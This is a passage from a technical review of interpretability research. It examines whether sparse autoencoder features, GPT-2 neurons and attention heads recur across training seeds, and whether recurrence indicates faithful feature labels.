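One source of the threshold is Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They added features from a 1,536-feature GPT-2 SAE one at a time to a 768-feature SAE. Features with no counterpart above 0.7 tended to improve the smaller SAE's reconstruction because they carried information it lacked. More similar features tended to make it worse because the SAE then added the same information twice. For SAEs on a Gemma model, they used 0.4. EleutherAI also chose 0.7, but because it excludes over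 99% of the features that get one partner when matched by decoder vectors and another when matched by encoder vectors.

Allowing an angle of 46 degrees is still lenient, because a feature can match one feature in a second run and another in a third even when those two are perpendicular to each other. A stricter threshold makes every type of SAE look less stable, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that the types still rank in broadly the same order.

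Decoder vectors also say nothing about when a feature fires. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two features can have identical decoder vectors and never fire together, or perpendicular ones and always fire in proportion. If the rest of the model were linear, the similarity of two features' effects on the output would be

similarity of effects = overlap in activation × cosine of the two vectors after the rest of the model has transformed them

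Two features with the same decoder vector and an activation overlap of 0.5 would then have an effect similarity of 0.5. Real models aren't linear, so this is an approximation.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, measured how often matched features in SAEs on image models have the same effect. Li ablated a feature, separately ablated its match from another seed, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size.

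| Setting | Matched pairs that pass | Pairs with encoder and decoder similarity above 0.7 | Of these, share that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 of 2,560 | 512 | 41% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 of 2,560 | 1,338 | 21% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 1,790 of 2,560 | 2,016 | 11% |

No pair that scored below 0.7 on either measure passed, nor did any pair whose second SAE had random decoder vectors. A close match therefore seems necessary, but not sufficient, for a pair to have the same effect. The worst setting may be unusual, since its SAEs had about 552 features active at a time, which is hardly sparse. Li could not tell whether features that pass keep the same name in the other SAE, because the available image annotations named too few features.

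### From two seeds to nine

Paulo and Belrose (2025) made seed dependence a prominent problem with *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then paired features across the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE, about 30% were.

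This definition is stricter than having any neighbour with similarity above 0.7, so percentages from different papers are often not comparable. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports percentages under both definitions, along with the average similarity to the nearest neighbour.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs. About 35% of the features in one SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same independent 42% chance of a match in each new run, only about 1% would remain unmatched. So some features are much more likely to return than others. Without such differences, seed stability could not help distinguish one feature from another. The unmatched share fell slowly as the number of seeds grew, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted it significantly better than one that falls to zero.

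Training for longer increased the overlap between seeds, while larger dictionaries and more active features reduced it. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) also reports that the share of features with a match fell from 91.8% in dictionaries of 512 features to 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768, though the largest SAEs also had twice as many features active at once. But on layer 4 of GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of features that almost never reappear with new seeds fell from 22% to 9% as the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536.

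### Ninety-six seeds

With only two seeds, a feature that returns half the time has an even chance of looking shared. Gerasimov and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no answer with a rate. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, 64 of them active per token, on a billion tokens of web text. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder vector with a similarity of at least 0.7. If feature i has a match in Xᵢ of them, its reappearance rate is

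p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ / 95

A feature's rate is the share of the 95 runs in which it returns. Features with a rate of at least 0.95 count as stable, and those with a rate of at most 0.05 count as unstable. The average rate was about 0.75. Roughly half of the features were stable and a tenth were unstable, so comparisons between the two groups leave out more than a third of the dictionary.

All 96 runs used the same data order, as Paulo and Belrose's runs did. Only the starting weights differed. Shuffling the data as well might make features look less stable.

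The type of SAE made a large difference. In this table, explained variance is the share of variation in the model's activations that the SAE reproduces.

| Type | Features active per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
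| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

A stability figure means little without the reconstruction score, because stability and reconstruction mostly trade off. The standard SAE was by far the most stable and had the worst reconstruction. Allowing a TopK SAE more active features improved its reconstruction but made it less stable. HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work at several sparsity levels, gave up some reconstruction for stability. JumpReLU was a partial exception, since with 93 active features it matched the best TopK reconstruction and had a third as many unstable features.

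Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap in standard SAEs than in TopK ones. Song and colleagues found the reverse on Pythia-160M, where the standard SAE had the lowest PW-MCC. This may be partly because PW-MCC averages over the whole dictionary, and a large share of their standard SAE's features were very rarely active and hardly ever matched.

More training didn't remove the instability. As Gerasimov and colleagues raised the training data from 10 million tokens to 10 billion, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. Across other models and layers it ranged from 0.5%, on a late layer of Gemma-2 2B, to 47%, on a middle layer of Pythia-160M with the largest dictionary.

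The team found a way to avoid the trade-off. They pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, built a new SAE from the features that recurred most often, and trained it briefly. It reconstructed almost as well as an ordinary SAE, and the average detection score rose from 0.818 to 0.850. However, this method requires training the other SAEs first.

### What stable features contribute to the model

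Stable features fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18%. Removing equal numbers of each would therefore take more activity from the stable group and make it look more important. To allow for this, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing 100 stable features takes away an average of 0.44 activations per token, and removing 400 unstable ones takes away 0.72, so the difference in activity would now tend to make the unstable group look more important.

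They measured how much removing features damaged the SAE's reconstruction, then put the damaged reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. On both measures, removing the unstable features did little damage, while removing a quarter as many stable ones did much more. The result held when they rescaled each damaged reconstruction to its original length, so it wasn't just caused by smaller activations.

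This is good evidence that stable features are more important as a group. Some of this result is expected, because SAEs are trained to reduce reconstruction error, so almost any run will find a feature that removes a lot of it. The effect on next-token prediction is more informative because the SAE wasn't trained on it, although larger errors in the activations would probably harm prediction more too. The test removed random groups of features, so it doesn't show whether any particular feature matters, stable or unstable.

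Features that matter to the model's output can also fail to recur across seeds. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs to preserve GPT-2's output instead of its activations. At layer 6, such an SAE needed about 28 active features per token to preserve the model's predictions as well as a standard SAE did with 69. Yet its features differed greatly from seed to seed, while the standard SAE's features were similar. When the team also trained the SAE to preserve the activations in later layers, its features became similar across seeds. Apparently, many different sets of features can produce the same output, and the additional requirement rules most of them out.

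### What the labels show

Paulo and Belrose scored each label on 100 passages where the feature was active and 100 where it wasn't. The average detection score was 0.72. Features that appeared in more of the nine SAEs had higher scores on average, but many that appeared in only one also scored well. One of these was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10, and the partner's label, about characters inside longer words, scored 0.56. Paulo and Belrose picked such examples for their contrast, so we can't infer from them how common good labels are among unshared features.

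Gerasimov and colleagues had the language model Qwen3-32B write a label for each feature and then tested the label on 14 other passages. Stable features were 4.5 times as likely as unstable ones to get a perfect score. We can't tell from this ratio how many labels were perfect, since 9% against 2% would give the same ratio as 90% against 20%.

The paper's other counts suggest a smaller difference between stable and unstable features at a lower score threshold. Among features that scored above 0.7, 1,020 were unstable and 6,547 were stable. Based on the paper's shares of unstable and stable features in this setting, these are roughly 64 to 78% of all unstable features and 77 to 89% of all stable ones. A researcher who discarded every unstable feature would lose many labels that meet this threshold.

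The test was lenient because, as the paper describes it, only two of the 14 passages were random, and the team chose the other 12 using the feature's activations. A judge who accepted every passage would score about 86%, so even a perfect score does little to rule out that a label is too broad.

The labels of unstable features were mostly about spelling, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, while those of stable features were more often about meaning or grammar, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the unstable features' labels and 11.3% of the stable features' labels, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. GPT-5 could tell stable features from unstable ones by their labels alone with 88% accuracy on a balanced set of 100.

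This raises another possible explanation for the difference in scores. Language models read tokens rather than letters, so they may apply labels about spelling less accurately, even when the labels are correct. Stability would then predict how easy a label is to check, either instead of or in addition to whether it is true. Comparing stable and unstable features that have the same kind of label would help separate these possibilities.

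The team also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Across a wide range of thresholds, far fewer features were stable than in the trained model, yet labels could still get high detection scores. Stability therefore revealed a problem that the detection scores did not. But a signal that separates a trained model from an untrained one may still separate good labels from bad ones poorly within a trained model.

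In its abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* nevertheless describes stability as "a practical faithfulness filter and null check". The results from the untrained model support its use as a null check. For its use as a faithfulness filter, the evidence on labels consists of detection scores, and the team didn't intervene on individual features to see whether they affect the model as their labels suggest.

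### How much firing frequency explains

Firing frequency is the baseline that seed stability has to beat, and Song and colleagues found that the two are strongly related. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) measured how well frequency alone predicts stability. They trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M and called a feature stable if it had a match in both other runs and unstable if it had a match in neither.

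They scored each predictor by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random stable feature above a random unstable one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Firing frequency | 0.610 |
| Crowding (average similarity to the ten nearest features in the same SAE) | 0.816 |
| Frequency and crowding | 0.818 |
| All six statistics tested | 0.869 |
| All except frequency | 0.869 |

Frequency was a weak predictor, and added nothing once the other statistics were known. This doesn't necessarily contradict Song and colleagues, because frequency may matter mainly for features that hardly ever fire. Lim and colleagues left out features that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, or about 76 times per million, to avoid just detecting dead features. That rule would have removed Song and colleagues' two least consistent groups, which fired fewer than 55 times per million.

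It is harder to say whether frequency explains the better labels. Gerasimov and colleagues accounted for frequency in the masking test but not when comparing detection scores. An earlier EleutherAI post on its two-seed experiment suggests that frequency may even have the opposite effect. Low-scoring features fired more often than high-scoring ones, whether or not they had a close match in the other SAE. If that holds generally, firing more often would tend to lower stable features' scores, so it couldn't explain why they score better. But the post only describes the pattern, and its SAEs were on a different model and a different part of the network, so stable and unstable features still need to be compared at equal frequency.

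### Why some features do not return

An unstable feature could be noise, or it could be one of several ways to describe something real. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effective rank of all the unstable decoder vectors in an SAE. Effective rank estimates how many dimensions a set of vectors uses. It was 59 to 65% of the 768 available dimensions for the unstable vectors, compared with about 80% for the same number of stable ones.

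The unstable features also occupied much the same region in every run. The main directions of one seed's unstable features accounted for another seed's unstable features almost as well as that seed's own main directions did. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable features from one SAE's decoder vectors worked about as well on another SAE. So different runs seem to put their unstable features in the same region of the activation space but divide it up differently. However, even 59% of 768 dimensions is about 450, so the region has room for much more than a few shared concepts.

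To check that this mechanism can produce instability, the team built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained with several different seeds recovered the 80 unrelated features almost perfectly in nearly every run. The features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true ones poorly.

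With eight features active at a time, the spark condition can't hold for features in a plane, so the activations don't determine which of them were really there. But the choice of directions within the plane can't fully explain the missing matches. If an SAE had spread 20 features evenly around the plane, every direction would have been within 9 degrees of one of them, and features in the plane would nearly always have had a match. The SAEs must have done something else, such as putting fewer features in the plane or mixing them with directions outside it.

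The team could still partly recover the true features. They took activations in which exactly one unstable feature was active, added back what the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and sorted the results into clusters. The centres of the clusters were closer to the true features than the SAE's own vectors were. The method required knowing how many features were in the plane, which nobody knows for a language model. The team acknowledges that the artificial model shows a possible cause of instability but doesn't prove that GPT-2's instability has the same cause.

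Lim and colleagues also tested whether stable features in crowded regions might be passing the 0.7 threshold by matching nearby directions that mean something else. They compared when matched features fire. The median correlation between the activations of a stable feature and its best match was 0.90, while for the second-best match it was at most 0.03. Most stable features in these SAEs seem to detect the same thing after retraining, though Lim and colleagues note that they would need interventions to show that matched features also play the same causal role.

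### Useful decomposition or failed replication

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a list of the features the model truly uses. There are many ways to divide the space, and each run finds one of them. On this view, a feature that appears in only one run is no more suspect than one way of dividing a map into regions, and should be judged by whether it helps with the task.

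An example from Leask and colleagues shows how a good decomposition can depend on the SAE. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, and use two to represent a blue square. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, and use only one. Training for sparsity favours the second. "Blue", "square" and "blue square" could all be accurate labels, even though the two SAEs share no features.

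Song and colleagues think consistency should be required. If features change from run to run, other researchers can't replicate findings about them, and somebody has to label every new SAE from scratch. Any circuit built from such features is also in doubt. They accept that single runs are useful for exploration, but want stronger claims, especially about safety, to rest on features with measured stability. They answer the pragmatic view by arguing that a useful decomposition is more useful if its parts are stable, and that a PW-MCC of about 0.80 shows that high consistency is possible.

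That figure conflicts less with Paulo and Belrose's 42% than it appears to, because PW-MCC is an average similarity, while the 42% is the share of features above a similarity threshold. If half of the pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and half had 0.60, the average would be 0.78, but only half of the features would count as shared.

A concept may not correspond to a single feature. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that Llama 3.1 8B represents concepts such as days of the week, colours and temperature as curved shapes, which they call manifolds. Days of the week form a loop, and moving the activations along it from Wednesday to Thursday changed the model's output smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does.

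A simplified case shows why such a concept has no unique set of features. Suppose the days lie on a circle in a plane. Feature activations can't be negative, but three features pointing 120 degrees apart are enough to reach every point, with at most two active at once. Rotating all three by 60 degrees works just as well. Each feature in the first set has a similarity of 0.5 to its nearest neighbours in the second, so no features would match under the 0.7 rule. Another SAE could use seven features, one for each day.

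In practice, Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs use an untidy mixture of these solutions and spread a concept over more features than it needs. When the concept was years, many features responded to the last digit and others to the decade. They argue that several sets of features can be equally valid, so we should expect different seeds to give different sets. They also warn that labelling such features one at a time can produce a meaning that isn't there, because only the group represents the concept. The same geometry could therefore produce unstable features whose labels are accurate and unstable features whose labels are wrong.

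The reproducible region that Gerasimov and colleagues found fits this account, but the labels fit less well because most of their unstable features seem to be about word fragments and capital letters, not days or colours. Spelling might have its own geometry, but nobody has shown that it produces these features. In addition, Bhalla and colleagues compared types of SAE and sparsity settings rather than seeds.

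The two sides may be able to agree on a better test, which is to check whether a particular group of features, such as the one for days of the week, returns when the SAE is retrained. Song and colleagues already propose looking for consistency in subspaces as well as in single features. Bhalla and colleagues offer a way to find the groups, based on which features tend to fire together and which exclude one another. Decoder similarity failed to find them because features that belong to the same concept can point in very different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues compared one large region containing all the unstable features, which is too coarse to show whether a particular group returns.

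## Retraining the model itself: neurons and attention heads that recur

When researchers retrain an SAE on the same language model, every run describes the same activations, so any disagreement between runs comes from the SAE. Retraining the language model changes what is being explained. Two models that start from different random weights may solve the same problem in different ways, and an explanation may then be true of one and false of the other. If a neuron has no counterpart in a second model, that alone is therefore no reason to doubt its label.

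Neurons and attention heads are parts of the model, so they can't be artefacts of an SAE. If much the same neuron appears in five models, the training data and architecture probably favour it whatever the starting weights. But its recurrence doesn't show that anyone has described it correctly.

The universality hypothesis is that networks trained on similar data learn analogous features and circuits. Chris Olah and colleagues proposed it in 2020 as one of three speculative claims about neural networks. If it is true, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of circuits and consult it for each new model. Otherwise, they may have to repeat their detailed circuit work for each one.

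Universality can mean that two models give the same answers, reach them by the same algorithm, hold the same information, or contain individual components that do the same job. Most of the evidence below concerns individual components. Two models could match in the other three ways without sharing any such components.

### Matching neurons across five models

In the founding study for language models, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues used five GPT-2 small models and five GPT-2 medium models, with only the random seed differing within each size. They regard a new seed as the smallest possible change to a model, so they expected less overlap between models that differ in size or data. They also expected each universal neuron to have a single meaning, and hoped that counting these neurons would give a rough estimate of how many neurons are meaningful.

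The team ran 100 million tokens of text through the models. For each neuron in one model, they correlated its activations with those of every neuron in the other four models and kept the best match from each.

With tens of thousands of candidates, some matches will look decent by chance. For a baseline, the team replaced the neurons in each layer with random mixtures of those neurons, which amounts roughly to rotating the layer, and found the best match among the mixtures. The mixtures carry the same information as the neurons, but the network doesn't compute with them. The score is the difference:

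excess correlation = average over the other models of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture)

Suppose a neuron's best matches in the other four models have correlations of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, which average 0.80, while the best mixtures average 0.25. Its excess correlation is 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they acknowledge that this threshold is arbitrary.

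About 1.3% of neurons passed in one GPT-2 medium model (1,253 of 98,304) and in Pythia-160M, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Model size can't fully explain the difference, because Pythia-160M is close in size to GPT-2 small, but the team wondered whether larger models have fewer universal neurons.

Neurons that matched well in one model generally matched well in all of them. For universal neurons, the gap between the best and worst of the four matches averaged only 0.105. Matching neurons also tended to be at a similar depth in the network.

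### Selective neurons and their labels

The universal neurons differed statistically from other neurons in the same layer. Before applying its activation function, a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant called the bias. Universal neurons had large negative biases, so the result was usually negative and they fired less often. The distribution of this result was also highly skewed, with a long tail of large positive values, and had high kurtosis, meaning that extreme values were more common than in a bell curve. Most other neurons had a skew of about 0 and a kurtosis of about 3, as in a bell curve.

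This profile, off by default and occasionally very active, suggests that the neuron detects one specific thing. Adding up many weak, unrelated signals would instead tend to produce a bell curve of activations. Universal neurons also had large weights. Gurnee and colleagues took this as a sign that the neurons were important, because weight decay constantly shrinks the weights during training.

A neuron's negative bias, skew and kurtosis can show that it responds to very little, but not that it responds to only one thing. A neuron that fired strongly on two rare and unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, could have the same statistics as one that fired on only one of them.

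Stable SAE features fire more often than unstable ones, but universal neurons fire less often than their neighbours. Anyone using recurrence as a signal therefore needs a separate frequency baseline for each kind of component.

The team examined many of the universal neurons to find out what they did, then wrote several hundred automated tests. Each test measured how much of the variation in a neuron's activation could be predicted from a yes-or-no property of the token, such as whether it contained a digit. Many neurons responded to a single word or part of a word. Eighteen of the 26 letters had a universal neuron that responded to the letter itself and, more weakly, to tokens beginning with it. One neuron fired almost exactly when the previous token contained a comma. Others responded to position in the text, grammar, or topics such as places in Canada.

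The claim that universal neurons usually have clear interpretations rests largely on this inspection. The team knew which neurons were universal and made no blind comparison with a matched group of other neurons. We therefore can't tell how much more often universal neurons get good labels than other neurons do, or whether their labels are more often true.

A few explanations did get a causal test. For example, one neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium had very large weights but hardly favoured any word over another. The team proposed that it controls the model's confidence. The last step before the prediction rescales the residual stream, so adding a large vector that favours no word shrinks everything else in the stream and makes the word probabilities more even.

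Fixing the neuron's activation at higher values made the predictions less certain, as expected, and barely changed the ranking of the correct token. Twenty random neurons had much less effect. But in some cases a higher activation made the model more certain, so the team concluded that the true mechanism may be more complicated.

They had found this neuron by looking at those with the largest weights, which they expected to be the most interesting. But most of the others just responded to the marker at the beginning of a text.

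### When universal neurons appear and what happens without them

A follow-up paper, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025), traced these neurons through training in five GPT-2 small models at three checkpoints, using 5 million tokens of text. The table gives the share of neurons that counted as universal.

| Excess correlation above | 25% of training | 50% of training | 75% of training |
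|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.6% | 11.0% | 11.3% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| 0.6 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

Most of the increase had happened before the first checkpoint, so the study can't show when universal neurons first appear. Their count depends far more on the threshold than on the stage of training. Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 multiplies the count by almost five.

More than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint, and in the last two layers the figure was consistently above 90%. Neurons in the middle layers changed status more often. Some of these changes may be trivial, since a neuron that drops from 0.51 to 0.49 stops counting as universal without having changed much.

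The team then set the activations of universal neurons to zero, which substantially changed the model's predictions and made them worse. Doing the same to non-universal neurons had little effect. Universal neurons in the first layer mattered by far the most.

This result is hard to interpret because the size of the control group is unclear. The paper refers to "control (non-universal) neurons" in one place and to "all non-universal neurons" in another. If the second description were accurate, GPT-2 would work almost normally with about 94% of its MLP neurons switched off. That is very hard to believe, so the control group was presumably much smaller.

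Weight size could also explain the result. Universal neurons tend to have large weights, and removing a neuron that adds a large vector to the residual stream will usually do more damage. A comparison with non-universal neurons whose weights are equally large would show whether recurrence predicts anything beyond size. The experiment is suggestive evidence that universal neurons matter as a group, but it didn't test any of their labels.

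### Attention heads that do not return

Most published circuits also involve attention heads. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) measured how well heads recur in a much larger set of models. They trained 26 variants of GPT-style models with 2, 4, 8 or 12 layers, running the training five times for each 12-layer variant and 50 times for each smaller one, for a total of 1,210 models.

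For any prompt, a head produces a table showing how much attention each token pays to each earlier one. Two models reading the same prompt produce tables with the same rows and columns, so the tables can be compared directly. The team calculated the cosine similarity between two heads' tables and averaged it over 100 prompts. A head's stability is

S(h) = average over the other models of (similarity of h to its best match in the same layer)

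In an 8-layer model, average stability fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. The same dip appeared in the other deep models, where the least stable layer was usually 40 to 80% of the way through. Letting heads match heads in other layers raised the scores only slightly.

Unlike the scores in the neuron studies, this one has no chance baseline, which may explain part of the dip. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in early and late layers resemble the other heads in their own layer, while heads in the middle layers are more distinctive. If all eight heads in a layer had the same attention pattern in every model, each would score 1.0, even though there would be no particular head to recover. Gurnee and colleagues note that heads often put all their attention on the first token, which effectively switches them off. Any two such heads would match almost perfectly.

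Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 words. Attention patterns can vary less on short prompts, so a figure such as 0.70 depends on the prompts as well as the heads.

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* measured each head's importance by silencing it in one model and recording how much worse the model predicted the 100 prompts. In later layers, silencing the less stable heads tended to do more damage. The abstract presents this as a general result for deeper layers, but the lay summary on the conference page says only that unstable heads are relatively more important "in some deeper layers".

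The more cautious version of the claim fits the data better. Each correlation compares only the 8, 12 or 16 heads in one layer, and Bali and colleagues describe the correlations as small and somewhat noisy. With eight heads, a correlation must be above about 0.7 or below about -0.7 to be significant at the 5% level. Still, nothing here suggests that a researcher could discard the unstable heads as unimportant. Among neurons, by contrast, the universal ones appear to matter more, so the link between recurrence and importance may depend on the type of component.

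Stability also depends on how the model is trained. Layers with larger query weights, which help determine what an attention head attends to, tended to be less stable. The correlations between weight size and stability were −0.51 and −0.82 in the two 12-layer variants, and ranged from −0.03 to −0.84 in the 8-layer variants. Most of the 2-layer variants have a correlation of exactly −1, which is uninformative because any two points lie on a line. Researchers can read this signal from a single model's weights, but only for whole layers.

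Based on this pattern, the team tried to make heads more stable by training matching sets of models with AdamW, a version of the Adam training algorithm that applies weight decay separately from its other updates. Heads became clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLPs, while prediction quality hardly changed. Two training methods can therefore produce models that predict about equally well but whose heads recur to different degrees. Nobody has tested whether explanations of the more stable heads are more faithful.

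Bali and colleagues warn that circuits not tested across models could be "stochastic artifacts" instead of robust accounts of a model's mechanisms. This conflates whether a circuit recurs in other models with whether the explanation of it is accurate. A circuit may exist only because of the random starting point of training, but an explanation of it can still be accurate for that model. Retraining shows whether a finding will carry over to other models. Someone monitoring one particular model needs the explanation to be right about that model, and can test it there.

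### Features that match only after a rotation

Directions in the residual stream are also hard to compare between models, because rotating the directions and the weights together leaves a model's computation unchanged, apart from some details of normalisation. Suppose one model represents plural nouns by the direction (1, 0) and past-tense verbs by (0, 1). Rotating everything by 90 degrees gives a second model that represents them by (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The two "plural" directions now have a cosine similarity of 0, and the first model's "past tense" direction is identical to the second model's "plural" direction.

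McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, argues that separately trained models differ in just this way. McCann trained SAEs on nine copies of Pythia-70M that differed in their seeds, and applied the SAE from one model to the activations of the others. It failed badly. McCann then looked for the rotation that best lined up the two models' activations on the same text:

R = the rotation that minimises ‖A₂R − A₁‖

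Each row of A₁ and A₂ holds one model's activations on one token. The table shows the range of average results across seven places in the network. Explained variance is 0 if a reconstruction is only as accurate as always guessing the average activation, and negative if it is less accurate.

| SAE applied to another model | Without rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
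| Correlation between a feature's activations in the two models | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Features with a correlation above 0.5 | 0 to 8% | 15 to 51% |

The rotations looked random. Their average distance from no rotation was 31.99, compared with about 32.00 for a random rotation in 512 dimensions. A test on their eigenvalues also found no difference from random rotations.

The recovery in explained variance is weaker evidence than it looks. In McCann's smaller test model, which checks whether brackets match, random noise with the same average and covariance as the real activations scored 0.94 to 0.98. An SAE can apparently reconstruct almost anything that varies in the right directions by the right amounts, whether or not the same features are present. The correlations are better evidence. They rose a lot after the rotation, but at most sites fewer than half the features can be said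 to fire at all consistently on the same text in both models. McCann attributes most of the difference between models to rotation and calls the remainder small, which seems to understate it.

The results also contain an unexplained conflict. When McCann trained a separate SAE on each model and compared decoder vectors without rotating them, the best matches had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93. If the models' coordinates were randomly rotated, that average should be only about 0.16, which is typical for the closest of 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions.

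According to McCann, the decoder vectors align while the encoders read from a rotated frame, but this doesn't explain how the decoders could align. One mundane possibility is that the SAEs all began training from the same random weights and many decoder vectors hardly moved. Comparing those vectors with their starting values would show whether this happened.

In a blog post about the result, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann asks readers to scrutinise the claim of randomness in particular. McCann also writes that finding a pair of large open models for which rotating the activations fails to improve reconstruction would refute the rotation account. The experiments used models with at most 70 million parameters.

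Cosine similarity alone is poor evidence about whether two models share a feature. A low value may only mean that the models' coordinates differ, and in McCann's results, features with high values still fired on different text. A better comparison would align the two models first and then check whether the matched features fire on the same text.

Some of the evidence on recurrence avoids this problem. SAEs trained on one model with different seeds share that model's coordinates. Neurons can't rotate freely, because the activation function acts on each one separately. Gurnee and colleagues also compared when neurons fire rather than their directions. Attention patterns are tables of weights between tokens, so rotation doesn't affect them either.

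Bali and colleagues also found the residual stream much more stable across models than the attention heads. But they measured this with centred kernel alignment, a similarity score that ignores rotations, so two models could get a perfect score and still have no direction in common.

### Are non-universal neurons harder to explain?

Gurnee and colleagues found few universal neurons and took this as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does. The neuron research of late 2026 makes that inference doubtful.

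A neuron can have a clear function and still fail the test for universality. Suppose one model has a neuron that fires on every day of the week, and another has seven neurons, one for each day. If the days are equally common and the neurons fire equally strongly, the first neuron's correlation with each of the seven is about 1/√7, or 0.38. That is below 0.5 even before subtracting the baseline. The days-of-the-week neuron and the Monday neuron would therefore count as non-universal, even though those labels are correct.

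A neuron's effect on the output may also recur even when the inputs that activate it do not. In all five GPT-2 medium models, neurons that promote a coherent group of words became steadily more common from about halfway through the network until the very end, where neurons that suppress such groups outnumbered them. Shone and Dunlap likewise interpret neurons by what they add to the output, and tested this by switching neurons off and by moving their outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers of a model. Comparing only when neurons fire would miss these similarities.

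Cammarata's 90% estimate and the universality figures together give a rough idea of how well recurrence could work as a filter. Suppose that 900 out of 1,000 neurons have one main job and 50 are universal, all of them among the 900.

| | One main job | Several jobs or unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Not universal | 850 | 100 | 950 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

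Even in this best case, keeping only the universal neurons would discard 850 of the 900 neurons with one main job. Universality would be good evidence that a neuron has one main job, but failing the test would lower the probability only from 90% to 89%.

The two percentages come from different models, so this is only an illustration. GPT-2's neurons are also simpler than those in most current models, where each activation is the product of two numbers and can be strongly positive or negative. Even if a neuron has one main function, a researcher's label for it may not be faithful.

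In an essay presented as a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that a model's architecture affects how easy its neurons are to explain. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret. Cammarata reports that 99 to 100% of them were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. Similarly, using the AdamW optimizer changed how well attention heads recur. Nobody has checked whether such changes make neurons both more explicable and more universal.

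It is also unclear how far the new results extend. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the work but points out that outsiders can't tell whether the techniques apply to commercial models with unpublished architectures. inneratom-ai found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number of them. The share falls from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. A complete explanation of what a large model does on one token could therefore involve a great many neurons, even if each one is clear.

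None of these studies scored the same neurons for both universality and faithfulness. Researchers could do this with the public GPT-2 models, without training new ones. They would label neurons without knowing which are universal, match universal and non-universal neurons for layer, firing frequency and weight size, and then apply the simulation test Tigges and colleagues used.

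## Forecasting how a feature behaves from its weights and activations

Measuring the weights and activation statistics of a single SAE takes very little compute compared with retraining, and several researchers have used them to forecast how individual features behave. Most attempts so far have aimed to predict how a feature steers the model, and a few have aimed to predict how good its label is.

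### Measuring a clean effect

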